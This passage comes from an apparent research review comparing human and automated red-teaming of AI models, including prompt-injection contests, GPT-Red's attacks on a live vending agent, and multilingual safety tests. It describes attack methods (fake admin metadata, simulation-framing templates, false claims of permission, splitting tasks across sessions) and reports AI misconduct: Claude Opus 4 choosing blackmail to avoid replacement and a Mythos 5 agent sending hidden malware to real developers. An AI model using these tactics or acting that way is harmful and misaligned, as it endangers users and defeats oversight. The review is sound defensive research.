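On every model, later attempts succeeded about as often as earlier ones. The models didn't learn during the contest, so contestants could keep using whatever worked. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attack with a few changed words still counted as new. One person's group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios. This steady success rate shows that persistent attackers kept succeeding, but not that they kept discovering new weaknesses. It also means that a longer contest would have left the success rate per attempt about the same, while the number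 of broken scenarios could have risen but not fallen.

Contestants varied widely in skill and effort. The 50 most active accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, a concentration similar to that among Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022. The average success rate therefore doesn't represent a typical contestant or the best one. However, Dziemian and colleagues found that most models faced a similar number of people, between 130 and 160, and that models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. This makes comparisons between models more reliable than comparisons between people and a program.

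### GPT-Red on the contest's scenarios

OpenAI built an internal copy of the contest. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios with human-written attacks, removed those attacks, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded "on 84% of scenarios compared to 13% for humans".

It isn't clear what the 13 per cent measures. The announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while the paper describes the same comparison as an average attack success rate. Neither description matches the contest's results. Contestants broke at least 35 per cent of the scenarios on every model, so 13 per cent is too low to be the share that at least one person broke, unless OpenAI chose unusually hard scenarios. It is also too high to be the success rate per attempt, which was no more than 8.5 per cent on any model.

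The figure fits better if OpenAI replayed saved human attacks on GPT-5.1 and averaged the results. Dziemian and colleagues did this with their collection of 2,679 successful attacks, and between 2.5 and 53 per cent worked, depending on the target. The paper's description of removing the original attack and writing a new one also suggests that each scenario in the collection came with a human attack. If so, most of the human attacks were written for other models, since only 109 of the 2,679 came from successes against GPT-5.1. The people who wrote the rest had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.1.

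Some evidence also supports a live comparison. According to the announcement, people and GPT-Red "independently proposed attacks against GPT‑5.1". Dziemian and colleagues also shared each developer's data with that developer, so OpenAI had the results of live attacks on its own models and could have calculated the figure from those. Wallace and colleagues don't state which method they used. Judging from the numbers, a replay seems more likely.

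The target model's settings may also have differed. During the contest, GPT-5.1 answered without extended reasoning, which the organisers had turned off for most models. Wallace and colleagues used a high level of reasoning in their later robustness tests, but they don't specify the level for this comparison. If they replayed the human attacks with reasoning turned on, the target was configured differently from the one in the contest. They also don't say whether GPT-Red's attacks had to stay hidden from the user, as most human attacks did.

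GPT-Red also had an important advantage in access. It could practise on GPT-5.1 with the tool from its training, although Wallace and colleagues don't say which kinds of feedback the tool gave it here. Contestants could also practise and watch the agent respond, but they had to work by hand and couldn't see the token log-likelihoods that the tool can return. Neither document reports how many practice queries were behind the 84 per cent, or how many hours or attempts were behind the 13 per cent.

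GPT-5.5, which OpenAI hadn't trained specifically to attack, did about as well as the human average when it wrote a single attack for each scenario without any access to the target. An expert with time to practise should beat that easily, so the human average is a low standard. The result is also some evidence that saved human attacks were replayed against GPT-5.1, because most of those attacks would then also have been written without seeing the target's responses.

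When Wallace and colleagues let GPT-5.5 practise on the target, its success rate rose significantly. GPT-Red, which had the same kind of access and had also trained as an attacker, did better still. The difference between 13 and 84 per cent therefore reflects both practice on the target and training. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 when both have equal access better measures what training added.

Wallace and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general. The scenarios were fixed in advance, and choosing scenarios is one of the main things a human red team could contribute. Still, the gap is large enough that GPT-Red almost certainly writes better injections for a given scenario than the average contest entry, and it does so without new training for each scenario. How it compares with the best contestants is unknown.

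### The comparisons side by side

The table includes the contest, although it had no automated side, because it supplied the scenarios for OpenAI's test.

| Study | Target | Human testers | Access | Budget | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B with four defences | Experienced red teamers, at least six per defence | People: chat over many turns. Programs: one message, and two could use internals | People: 30 minutes each, up to three per request. Programs: default settings | Share of 240 requests broken | People ahead by 19.6 to 65.4 points on three defences |
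| Mulla and colleagues | Chatbots in 30 challenges | 1,674 website users, some with scripts | Messages and replies for everyone | Average of 8 attempts by hand, 472.5 with scripts | Share of challenges solved, per person and challenge | By hand 47.6%, with scripts 69.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models in 41 agent scenarios | 464 contestants | Earlier conversation, required action and agent's responses | Three weeks, no fixed number of attempts | Successes per attempt, including practice | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
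| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest | Contestants, probably through saved attacks | GPT-Red: practice on the target. GPT-5.5: with and without practice. People: unclear | Not stated | Scenarios or average success rate | People 13%, GPT-5.5 without practice about the same, GPT-Red 84% |

In each of the three direct comparisons, the winning side also had an advantage in the design of the test, so the results don't show which side is better at thinking of attacks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, only the human red teamers could hold a conversation. Crucible's script users made 59 times as many attempts as those who worked by hand. GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.1, while many of the human attacks it competed with were probably written for other models. Some of these advantages are real benefits of automation, because a program can easily make hundreds of attempts.

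The results are still consistent with automated attackers improving over time. The 2024 programs did worse than human red teamers even though two of them could use the target's internals. In 2026, GPT-5.5 could match the average human attack without seeing the target's response. The targets and tasks were too different to measure how much of the change came from better attackers.

The ranking could change again if cost is included. The contest's prize money works out at about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.60 per success, but this leaves out the organisers' work, computing costs and the time of people who won nothing. OpenAI can spread the large cost of training GPT-Red over every later test, so GPT-Red may be cheap per attack for a developer that tests constantly but far too expensive for one that tests a single product once.

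A more informative experiment would give expert red teamers and an automated attacker the same unfamiliar target, the same feedback and the same judge. It would record how many scenarios each had broken after every hour and every hundred attempts. Nasr and colleagues' contest came closest to this, but only three people attempted every scenario that the automated search did. The experts could also use scripts or a model such as GPT-5.5, as many red teamers now would. This would show whether they add anything to what the automated attacker finds alone.

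Success rates don't show whether people and programs find the same faults, but the two overlap on at least one class of attack, the fake chain of thought. An early version of GPT-Red discovered it, and human contestants used it in nearly 14,000 attempts. Of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, it had the highest success rate, at 4.3 per cent.

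## What automated red teams miss

GPT-Red and the human contestants both worked in scenarios that other people had chosen. An attacker that works from a list of harms is not directed to look for harms the list omits. Measures of variety don't reveal these omissions, because they compare attacks with one another or with the list.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses this point to argue against replacing human red teams with automated ones. Gaikwad accepts that automation beats people on standard benchmarks, which is more than the mixed results of the direct comparisons support, but the argument doesn't depend on it. It makes three claims:

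1. A harm taxonomy reflects the people who wrote it. Today's standard ones assume the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions.
2. A test built from a taxonomy rarely reveals harms that the taxonomy leaves out.
3. Automated methods can't close this gap, because they search the known categories without working out that one is missing. Noticing a missing category usually takes familiarity with a place where the harm occurs.

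Suppose the homework tutor often suggests that pupils write about their family's beliefs. This is harmless in most places but could endanger a family in a country that punishes people for leaving the state religion. If the publisher's list covers only cheating, bullying and swearing, an automated attacker could search for years without reporting the problem.

An automated attacker with a fixed list of harms and a fixed judge will, almost by definition, miss harms outside the list, because finding them earns no reward. But a program may be able to help write a better list.

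### Precedents in cryptography and medicine

Gaikwad compares AI testing with two older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system mainly by its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that criminals had almost always exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and weak staff procedures rather than breaking the mathematics. Researchers later found that they could recover a secret key by measuring a device's calculation time or power use, and could break some systems by causing hardware errors.

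Gaikwad credits these discoveries to people with backgrounds in subjects that cryptographers had ruled out of scope. But the papers cited for the timing and hardware-error attacks appeared at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, two of cryptography's main conferences. The example is therefore stronger evidence for bringing in different expertise than for going outside the profession.

The medical examples are about who took part in the tests. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

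However, the regulator excluded women deliberately, so it knew whom the trials had left out. Researchers had documented the oximeter problem in 2005, fifteen years before the better-known study. In both cases, somebody knew about the gap long before anyone closed it. A more varied red team will therefore help only if the developer acts on what it reports. Gaikwad similarly attributes the eventual reforms to new funding, venues and legal requirements.

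### A small test in six languages

Gaikwad also tested whether an English benchmark misses failures in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, received 100 HarmBench requests in English and in machine translations into five other languages. A small version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The test took about two hours on a laptop.

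The published results leave out 25 requests for copyrighted text. The model reproduced English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so Gaikwad concluded that these requests measured ability instead of safety. The table shows the number of unsafe answers to the other 75.

| Language | 50 standard requests | 25 requests with background text | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
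| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The five other languages produced 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, or 9.3 per cent. If language made no difference, the chance that all 35 would fall outside English would be

$$\binom{375}{35}\Big/\binom{450}{35}\approx 0.0013.$$

The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the classifier that judged the answers may have been biased. If it wrongly flagged 9 per cent of harmless answers in the other languages and none in English, the table would look much the same even if the model never misbehaved. Gaikwad acknowledges that nobody checked the labels. No Yoruba speaker read the six flagged answers to requests with background text.

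Translation is another weak point. Gaikwad repeated the calculation using only requests on which two translation programs broadly agreed, and no language's rate moved by more than 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad treats the results as a lower bound because requests written by native speakers might work better. But a clumsy translation could also make the rate too high by hiding a request's harmful meaning from the model.

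Even if every label is correct, the test doesn't show that the taxonomy lacks a category, because all the failures involved harms that HarmBench already lists. The test suggests that testers should try more languages. Once somebody had chosen the languages, a program running on a laptop found the failures.

Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker confined to an English-centred taxonomy finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as people from those settings do.
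- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
- Reports of incidents reach developers equally well in every language, and developers fix non-English problems as quickly as English ones.

The small test is relevant only to the random spread of harms. Developers can add missing harms to their lists after people encounter them, but Gaikwad argues that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news and so miss people whom journalists don't reach. Developers can also learn from complaints within their own products, which don't depend on news coverage. Those complaints may still over-represent users who know how to report a problem and write in a language the reviewers understand.

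### Automated testing outside English

Gaikwad's most striking figure for failures outside English comes from MM-ART, an automated red-teaming method that Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) developed at Amazon and describe in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. A model writes an opening message from five human examples in one of seven harm categories. A program translates the message, sends it to the target and translates the answer back into English. An attacker model then writes the next message in English, and this continues for five turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the English version of the conversation.

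The researchers report up to 195 per cent more failures than in the usual single-message English test. That figure combines the effects of a different language and a longer conversation. The table gives the share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer, averaged over four target models.

| Language | After one turn | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

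The 195 per cent increase is the rise from 21 to 62. After five turns in both languages, the Japanese rate was still about 72 per cent higher than the English one. This large gap is better evidence about the effect of language because the number of turns was the same.

Singhania and colleagues also compared human and machine translations of the same opening prompts, in languages from Italian to Bengali, and found that the success rates differed by less than five percentage points. Poor translation of the prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the judge still relied on machine translations of the answers.

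Singhania and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3, which Gaikwad used as the judge, reported success rates four to five times lower than Claude did. A manual review suggested that Llama Guard 3 had missed many unsafe answers but that its flags were usually right. This gives only weak support to Gaikwad's 35 flagged answers, because Singhania and colleagues gave the classifier English translations and Gaikwad doesn't mention translating the answers back. Gaikwad's zero for English may also be too low, since the classifier may have missed unsafe answers there too.

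MM-ART shows that automated red teams can find many failures outside English. The translation service it uses supports 75 languages, so adding one of them to the tests takes little extra work. People chose the seven categories and wrote the first examples, so the study doesn't show that automation can find a category people missed. The attacker also generated every message in English before translation, so it was unlikely to use local slang, religious references or the mix of languages people use in conversation.

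The failures don't follow a simple split between Western and non-Western settings either. Averaged over all six models, the five-turn rate was 71 per cent in Japanese, 66 per cent in Hindi and 59 per cent in Arabic. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better in French than in English. Singhania and colleagues suspect that developers train models for safety mainly on short English conversations, which would explain why the models are weaker in longer conversations and in other languages.

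### Whether a model can extend the list

Some automated red-teaming methods, including Beutel and colleagues' method and AutoRedTeamer, create their own requests instead of working from a fixed set, though people still supply the starting examples or category. If asked, a model trained on text about many countries might also suggest harms an American team would overlook.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what models can do when they start from local knowledge. The researchers used queries that 155 specialists in six African countries had written for a Google project. The specialists included health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. For each query, they told GPT-5 the country, subject and any sensitive characteristic involved, such as ethnicity. GPT-5 then wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models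 wrote conversations in which an assistant followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages.

The researchers used this material to test guardrails, which are models that check whether an assistant's answers break a safety rule, and some general-purpose models doing the same job. The table shows some of their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged conversations that broke a rule with the share of rule-breaking conversations that the model flagged. A perfect score is 100.

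| Model | Everything in English | Only the conversation translated | Rules and conversation translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Most of the models tested in *UbuntuGuard* did much worse in African languages. An automated red team that used one of them as its judge would misjudge more answers in those languages, even if the attacker worked well. *UbuntuGuard* doesn't test attackers directly. *AfriGuard* (2026) cites a newer benchmark, TukaBench, designed for jailbreaks in African languages.

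The high English scores complicate Gaikwad's argument. The general-purpose models applied rules about African settings almost perfectly when the rules were in English, so their difficulty was mostly with the languages. The task may have been easier than it sounds, because models wrote the conversations and may have made the violations obvious. Machine translation also limited the benchmark's coverage, because the Tumbuka translations scored so badly on an automatic quality check that the researchers dropped the language.

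The specialists supplied the starting queries, so we don't know whether GPT-5 would have identified the same problems on its own. To test this directly, researchers could ask a model and a group of local specialists to list harms for the same country separately. A second group of specialists could then judge both lists and count the serious harms each missed.

### What testers' backgrounds change

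Gaikwad also cites *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that testers catch the failures their backgrounds prepare them to expect. In *STAR*, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot at Google DeepMind. A program assembled each person's instructions from up to five settings, including the rule to break, how hard to push and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. About half of the attacks on a group came from its own members.

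Membership of the targeted group made no clear difference to attack success. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of conversations and other people in 29 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Membership did affect how people judged the answers. Members found a violation in 45 per cent of conversations, compared with 39 per cent for other annotators. Most of that difference came from hate speech, where the figures were 50 and 41 per cent. (The paper's text gives 30 per cent instead of 39 for the other annotators, but its tables don't support that figure.)

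Group members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Other annotators more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a prejudiced remark, and more often excused answers that came with a disclaimer. Background therefore seems to matter more for recognising a harmful answer than for eliciting one. All participants lived in the United States and all the attacks were in English, so the experiment can't show what testers from other countries would add.

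Weidinger and colleagues had two annotators rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another verdict. Some disagreements showed that the rules were unclear, for example about whether a story that contains a stereotype also promotes it. If a judge returns only a score, a developer can't see from it that a rule needs work.

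*STAR* also contains evidence that human red teams have blind spots. The researchers compared the subjects of their own red-team conversations with those from Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and users who had flagged a chatbot's replies as undesirable. About 30 per cent of the users' conversations were about advice and recommendations, compared with little more than 1 per cent of any red team's. Another 13 per cent were about software or image analysis, which the red teams hardly touched.

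Users probably flagged many answers for being unhelpful, so this difference doesn't measure how much danger the testers missed. But the two earlier red teams had fairly open instructions, and their attacks still clustered around a few subjects. Replacing an automated red team with people won't broaden a test much if the people all try the same familiar things.

### Failures that no list contained

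Human testers have found some failures before anyone had a test for them. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. A judge reading a transcript would have missed this, because a transcript does not record how the voice sounds. Once the failure was known, OpenAI built an automatic check for departures from the approved voice.

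Testers of the image generator DALL-E also found "visual synonyms" that got around its defences against sexual content. These were a new way to cause a known harm, so an automated attacker could in principle have been rewarded for finding them. Voice imitation is better evidence for Gaikwad's argument because a judge that checked only the words would have missed it.

After each round of testing, OpenAI has to decide whether its existing policies cover what the testers found. If they don't, it may write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave. An automated judge that applies the existing policies would pass an answer they don't cover.

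CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion after that year's DEF CON. Participants used software to run prompts repeatedly against a model, but they still had to decide which flaws to look for. The organisers defined a flaw as a significant departure from the model's published documentation, and a team of judges spent the whole weekend reviewing reports by hand. The software mainly automated repetitive work, so its limits don't necessarily apply to later automated attackers that plan their own attacks.

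OpenAI's examples show that outside testers can find new kinds of failure, but not how often they do. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many tests found nothing new, or whether an automated attacker with the same access would have found the same problems.

### Faults in the surrounding system

Human red teams can also examine how a model works with the software around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one example from more than 80 operations at Microsoft. The testers used prompt injections in a less common language to identify a product's internal functions, then an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called them. Running the script sent out private user data. The testers wrote the injections by hand, and the attack depended on understanding how the parts of the product worked together.

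The Microsoft team recommends starting with the damage a product could do and working back to the attacks that could cause it. A model that summarises patient records, for example, poses greater risks than the same model helping with fiction. The team also simulates ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident, whereas many automated methods reward only hostile inputs.

Sometimes the team explores a harm that existing benchmarks don't measure. To study persuasion, for example, the team jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software to build a system that could try to scam someone in a spoken conversation. This showed that somebody could build such a system from available parts, but it didn't show how many people the system would fool.

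Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own experience and don't compare it with automated testing of the same products. They also rely on automation, because Microsoft has so many products that testing them entirely by hand became impractical. Microsoft's PyRIT software helps the team cover more risks.

GPT-Red has since shown that an automated attacker can attack a working system, not only a model. Wallace and colleagues gave the attacker a description of the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its objectives, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. But people chose the objectives and built the simulation, which is much of the work Microsoft's testers do at the start of an operation.

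### Images and longer conversations

Automated red teams now go beyond single text messages. GOAT and MM-ART hold conversations, and GPT-Red's training includes conversations and images. Microsoft's testers found by hand that one model often followed harmful instructions in an image after refusing them as text. GPT-Red has since produced image attacks, including a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a fraudulent web address.

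Claims that testing with images and conversations inherently requires human attackers are out of date. Singhania and colleagues even complain that it is human red teams that rarely cover new languages and media, because the work is slow and expensive.

It is less clear how well automated attackers do in these areas. Image attacks and conversations were a smaller part of GPT-Red's training, and Wallace and colleagues report some success in every setting but give no separate success rates for these two. They also describe no environments with sound, the medium in which GPT-4o imitated its users' voices.

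### Specialist judgement and gradual harm

Some answers are dangerous because they are wrong in a way that only a specialist would notice. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge conversations about medicine and fact-checkers judge those about public affairs. OpenAI had scientists assess the laboratory procedures that its o1 models wrote. Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve at advanced subjects, fewer people will know enough to judge the risk. An automated judge doesn't solve this problem, because it may make the same mistakes as the target. Automated attackers that refuse to write about weapons or self-harm can also leave gaps in the subjects where specialists matter most.

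Some harms may build up even though no single answer is harmful. Suppose an AI tutor improves every draft a pupil sends. Each correction is useful, but after a year the pupil may be unable to write an essay alone. An automated judge that looks for harmful replies would pass every conversation.

Gaikwad cites a controlled study of 118 people in India and the United States that suggests how such an effect could arise. In the study, writing assistants moved people's work towards Western styles and helped the American participants more than the Indian ones. An assistant could do this without making any suggestion that breaks a safety rule.

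Longer automated conversations would help only up to a point. MM-ART stopped after five turns, when its success rate was still rising, and even the human conversations in *STAR* averaged only about 16 turns. A tester could simulate a pupil using the tutor for a year, but the result would depend on the simulation's assumptions about how pupils change. Checking those assumptions would require following real pupils.

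## Whether the findings carry over to live systems and real misuse

Most of the results so far come from stand-ins such as copies of products, invented offices and lists of forbidden requests. A developer also needs to know whether an attack that works on a stand-in works on the real system, whether an outsider could carry it out, and whether success would help that person do harm.

### From a simulation to a working vending machine

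GPT-Red's attack on the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office is the most direct test of whether the findings carry over to live systems. The agent, Vendy, is made by Andon Labs. It talks with customers on Slack, tracks stock, changes prices and orders products. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red only partial knowledge of the model and software behind Vendy. After trying many messages in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, two of which involved a price of 50 cents.

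The successful attack contained false metadata, text made to look like the system's own record of who sent a message. It identified the sender as a trusted administrator, and Vendy accepted this. A program that checks the sender's account independently of the model would probably have stopped this version of the attack. The lowest price the system allowed was fifty cents. If ordinary software enforces that minimum, it limits the loss on each sale even when an attacker has completely fooled the agent.

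The test shows that practice in a simulation can be enough to break a working system. It doesn't show how often this would work, because it covered one agent and three goals, and Wallace and colleagues don't say how many messages GPT-Red sent to the live agent. They also supplied the simulation, which an outsider would have had to build, perhaps by chatting with Vendy while buying snacks over a few weeks.

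### Replaying attacks on other models

GPT-Red could develop an attack specifically for Vendy, but a saved attack can't adapt, so replaying it on another model is a harder test of whether it carries over. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on versions of GPT that it hadn't trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models than on the later ones, in some cases nearly twice as often.

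In a much larger test, Dziemian and colleagues replayed their 2,679 saved contest attacks on the 13 models in the contest and on two others. The success rate was lowest on Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.5 per cent, and highest on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, at 53 per cent. It was 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which the contestants had not attacked.

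Part of that last difference comes from how the researchers chose the attacks. They took up to nine successes for each model in each of 41 scenarios, so as many as 369 had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all of those worked again, the other attacks must have succeeded against it about 36 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems more robust, at least to attacks from its predecessor's time.

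Attacks carried over much better from robust models to weak ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen failed every time against Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they did well on other weak models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to get past strong safety training.

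Some of this may simply be because all 44 attacks come from scenarios in which someone broke Claude Opus 4.5, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on any model. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for the next, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Still, a tester who can practise only on a weak open model will probably learn little about a robust closed one.

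The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. Because they chose only attacks that hadn't transferred, this set can't be used to estimate how often Qwen attacks transfer in general. The replay results are better evidence of that rate.

At the other extreme, the group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios also worked across nine models. These attacks describe the conversation as a simulation and include a fake control panel, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as commands from whoever runs the simulation. To find such groups, Dziemian and colleagues converted the successful attacks into embeddings, linked any two with a similarity above 0.8, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. They found five groups, the second most widespread of which covered only eight scenarios.

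The researchers call these groups "universal", which is a little strong. They built the groups only from successful attacks, so the results don't show how often the same template failed. Nine models and 21 scenarios make 189 combinations, and 63 attacks that each succeeded once could cover at most a third of them. The group does show that a developer can't assume an attack works on only one product. Someone who finds a template like this on an email assistant might reuse it on a shopping assistant after changing a sentence.

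Broader attack strategies carried over less well between kinds of agent. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the strategies separately for agents that use software tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Only one strategy appeared in the top three for more than one kind of agent. A developer who has thoroughly tested a model as an email agent may therefore know rather little about how it behaves as a coding agent.

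### What attackers know and how many tries they get

Contestants knew the conversation so far, the action they had to cause, and which tools the agent had used. An attacker outside a contest who wanted an assistant to hide a particular email would first have to learn the email's identification number and the name of the tool that marks messages as read. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected text.

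The contest gave attackers a generous amount of information, but a more skilful attacker could still exceed its success rates. GPT-Red later appeared to do much better in scenarios from the same contest. The contest also allowed only one injection per conversation, so an attacker couldn't respond to the agent's actions and try again in the same conversation.

The model's settings matter too. Most models in the contest ran without extended reasoning, while many products leave it on. Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks in both modes on only one model, Kimi K2, and reasoning lowered the success rate from 35 to 30 per cent. The realism of the scenario may also matter. Attacks on coding agents, whose conversations came from real programming sessions, succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent for agents using other tools. The researchers suspect the rate was lower because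 the coding conversations looked more like the models' safety training. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the gap only hints that artificial scenarios exaggerate the danger.

Tests of a bare model also leave out the defences around it. Google says it protects its Gemini models with classifiers, safeguards in the model itself and the removal of malicious accounts. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic has added filters to its most capable models that block prohibited hacking requests as they arrive. OpenAI also bans accounts, and by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules (OpenAI, 2025).

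A simple calculation shows how much a ban can change. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads to a ban with probability $b$. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{p+b-pb}.$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a tester with no risk of a ban will eventually succeed. A real attacker who also faces a 5 per cent chance of a ban on each attempt has only a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to 84 per cent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the developer doesn't connect the accounts.

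Some real attackers use several accounts. OpenAI describes a Russian-language operator who managed several and hid behind intermediary servers. Bans can also be slow. One person used a false pretext with Gemini for several weeks before Google caught them.

The calculation doesn't fit indirect prompt injection at all, because the attacker may not have an account with the developer. Someone who plants text on a web page has little chance to practise on the victim's agent, but the attack gets another chance to work each time an agent reads the page. If an injection works 0.5 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in the contest, and agents read it 10,000 times, it should succeed about 50 times. Dziemian and colleagues make the same point about agents that handle thousands of outside texts a day.

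A product can be safer than the test suggests against some attackers but not others. To check this, a developer would have to run the attacks through the complete product, with its filters on, using test accounts that the monitoring team doesn't know about.

### Models that recognise a test

A target model may also detect that it is in a test and change its behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 a simulated office job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model chose blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test.

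These numbers don't prove that suspicion caused the better behavior. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model happened to write, and whatever led it to suspect a test could also have made blackmail less attractive. The experiment also looked at misconduct that nobody had asked for, and a jailbreak test might show a smaller difference. But a gap this large is a good reason to worry that a clean result is partly due to the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

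A model can also behave worse when it believes that nothing is real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes 122 test runs that the British AI Security Institute carried out in July 2026 on two simulated company networks. The institute had asked for the model developers' safety classifiers to be turned off to see what the models could do without them. In one run, an agent based on Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 searched the real internet for information and mistook two unconnected software developers for targets. It invented identities, submitted code with hidden malware to their project and pressed them to accept it.

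At one point the agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. One developer refused the code, and the institute hasn't found any resulting harm. Across the seven models tested, investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions.

Attackers exploit the same confusion. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, participants using the most widespread template told the model that it was in a simulation. People who misuse chatbots often say that their target is a practice exercise, as the next examples show. Training a model to be less cautious when it recognises a test would make such attacks easier.

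### Jailbreaks that people share and requests that criminals make

Early collections of jailbreaks came mainly from enthusiasts. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *"Do Anything Now"*, gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Many were long texts that told a chatbot to play a character without rules. The five most effective succeeded 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of these had been online for over 240 days. These results are now dated, since developers have had years to train their models on such prompts.

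For *WildTeaming*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) searched a broader source, logs of ordinary chatbot conversations, for jailbreak tactics and sorted them into about 5,700 groups. A language model then combined several tactics to write each new attack. Nobody had asked these users to break anything, so their tactics were a better sample of everyday behavior than a contest would provide. But tactics used for minor misuse, such as getting a chatbot to write a rude poem, don't necessarily show how someone would use one to break into a bank.

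Evidence about how criminals use AI models comes partly from developers, who can read the conversations of accounts they catch, and partly from security companies. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs that hackers had left on computers while using tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the hacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

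People often claimed to own the equipment they were attacking. They also often claimed to be taking part in a "capture the flag" contest, in which people practise hacking on systems built for the purpose, or a "bug bounty" program, in which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Some people wrote their permission into files that the coding agent reads at the start of each session. Others split a job across several sessions and files so that no single request looked dangerous. The operators of one platform used neutral verbs in their instructions, and their agents carried out the steps without seeing the whole plan.

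In one of Talos's cases, a person planned to send a fake account update to each of tens of millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that people on one of the lists had never signed up for the service. After the person claimed that the addresses belonged to former users, the model stopped objecting and invented an innocent explanation for the lists' suspicious names. Other statements in the same logs contradicted that explanation.

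In another case, a model wrote a tool for flooding websites with traffic after its user said the tool was for testing a home network. The model began to object when nearly 2,000 Android televisions had connected to the system, but it had already written the basic tool. It kept objecting after that, so a judge that read only the last few replies would have recorded a series of refusals.

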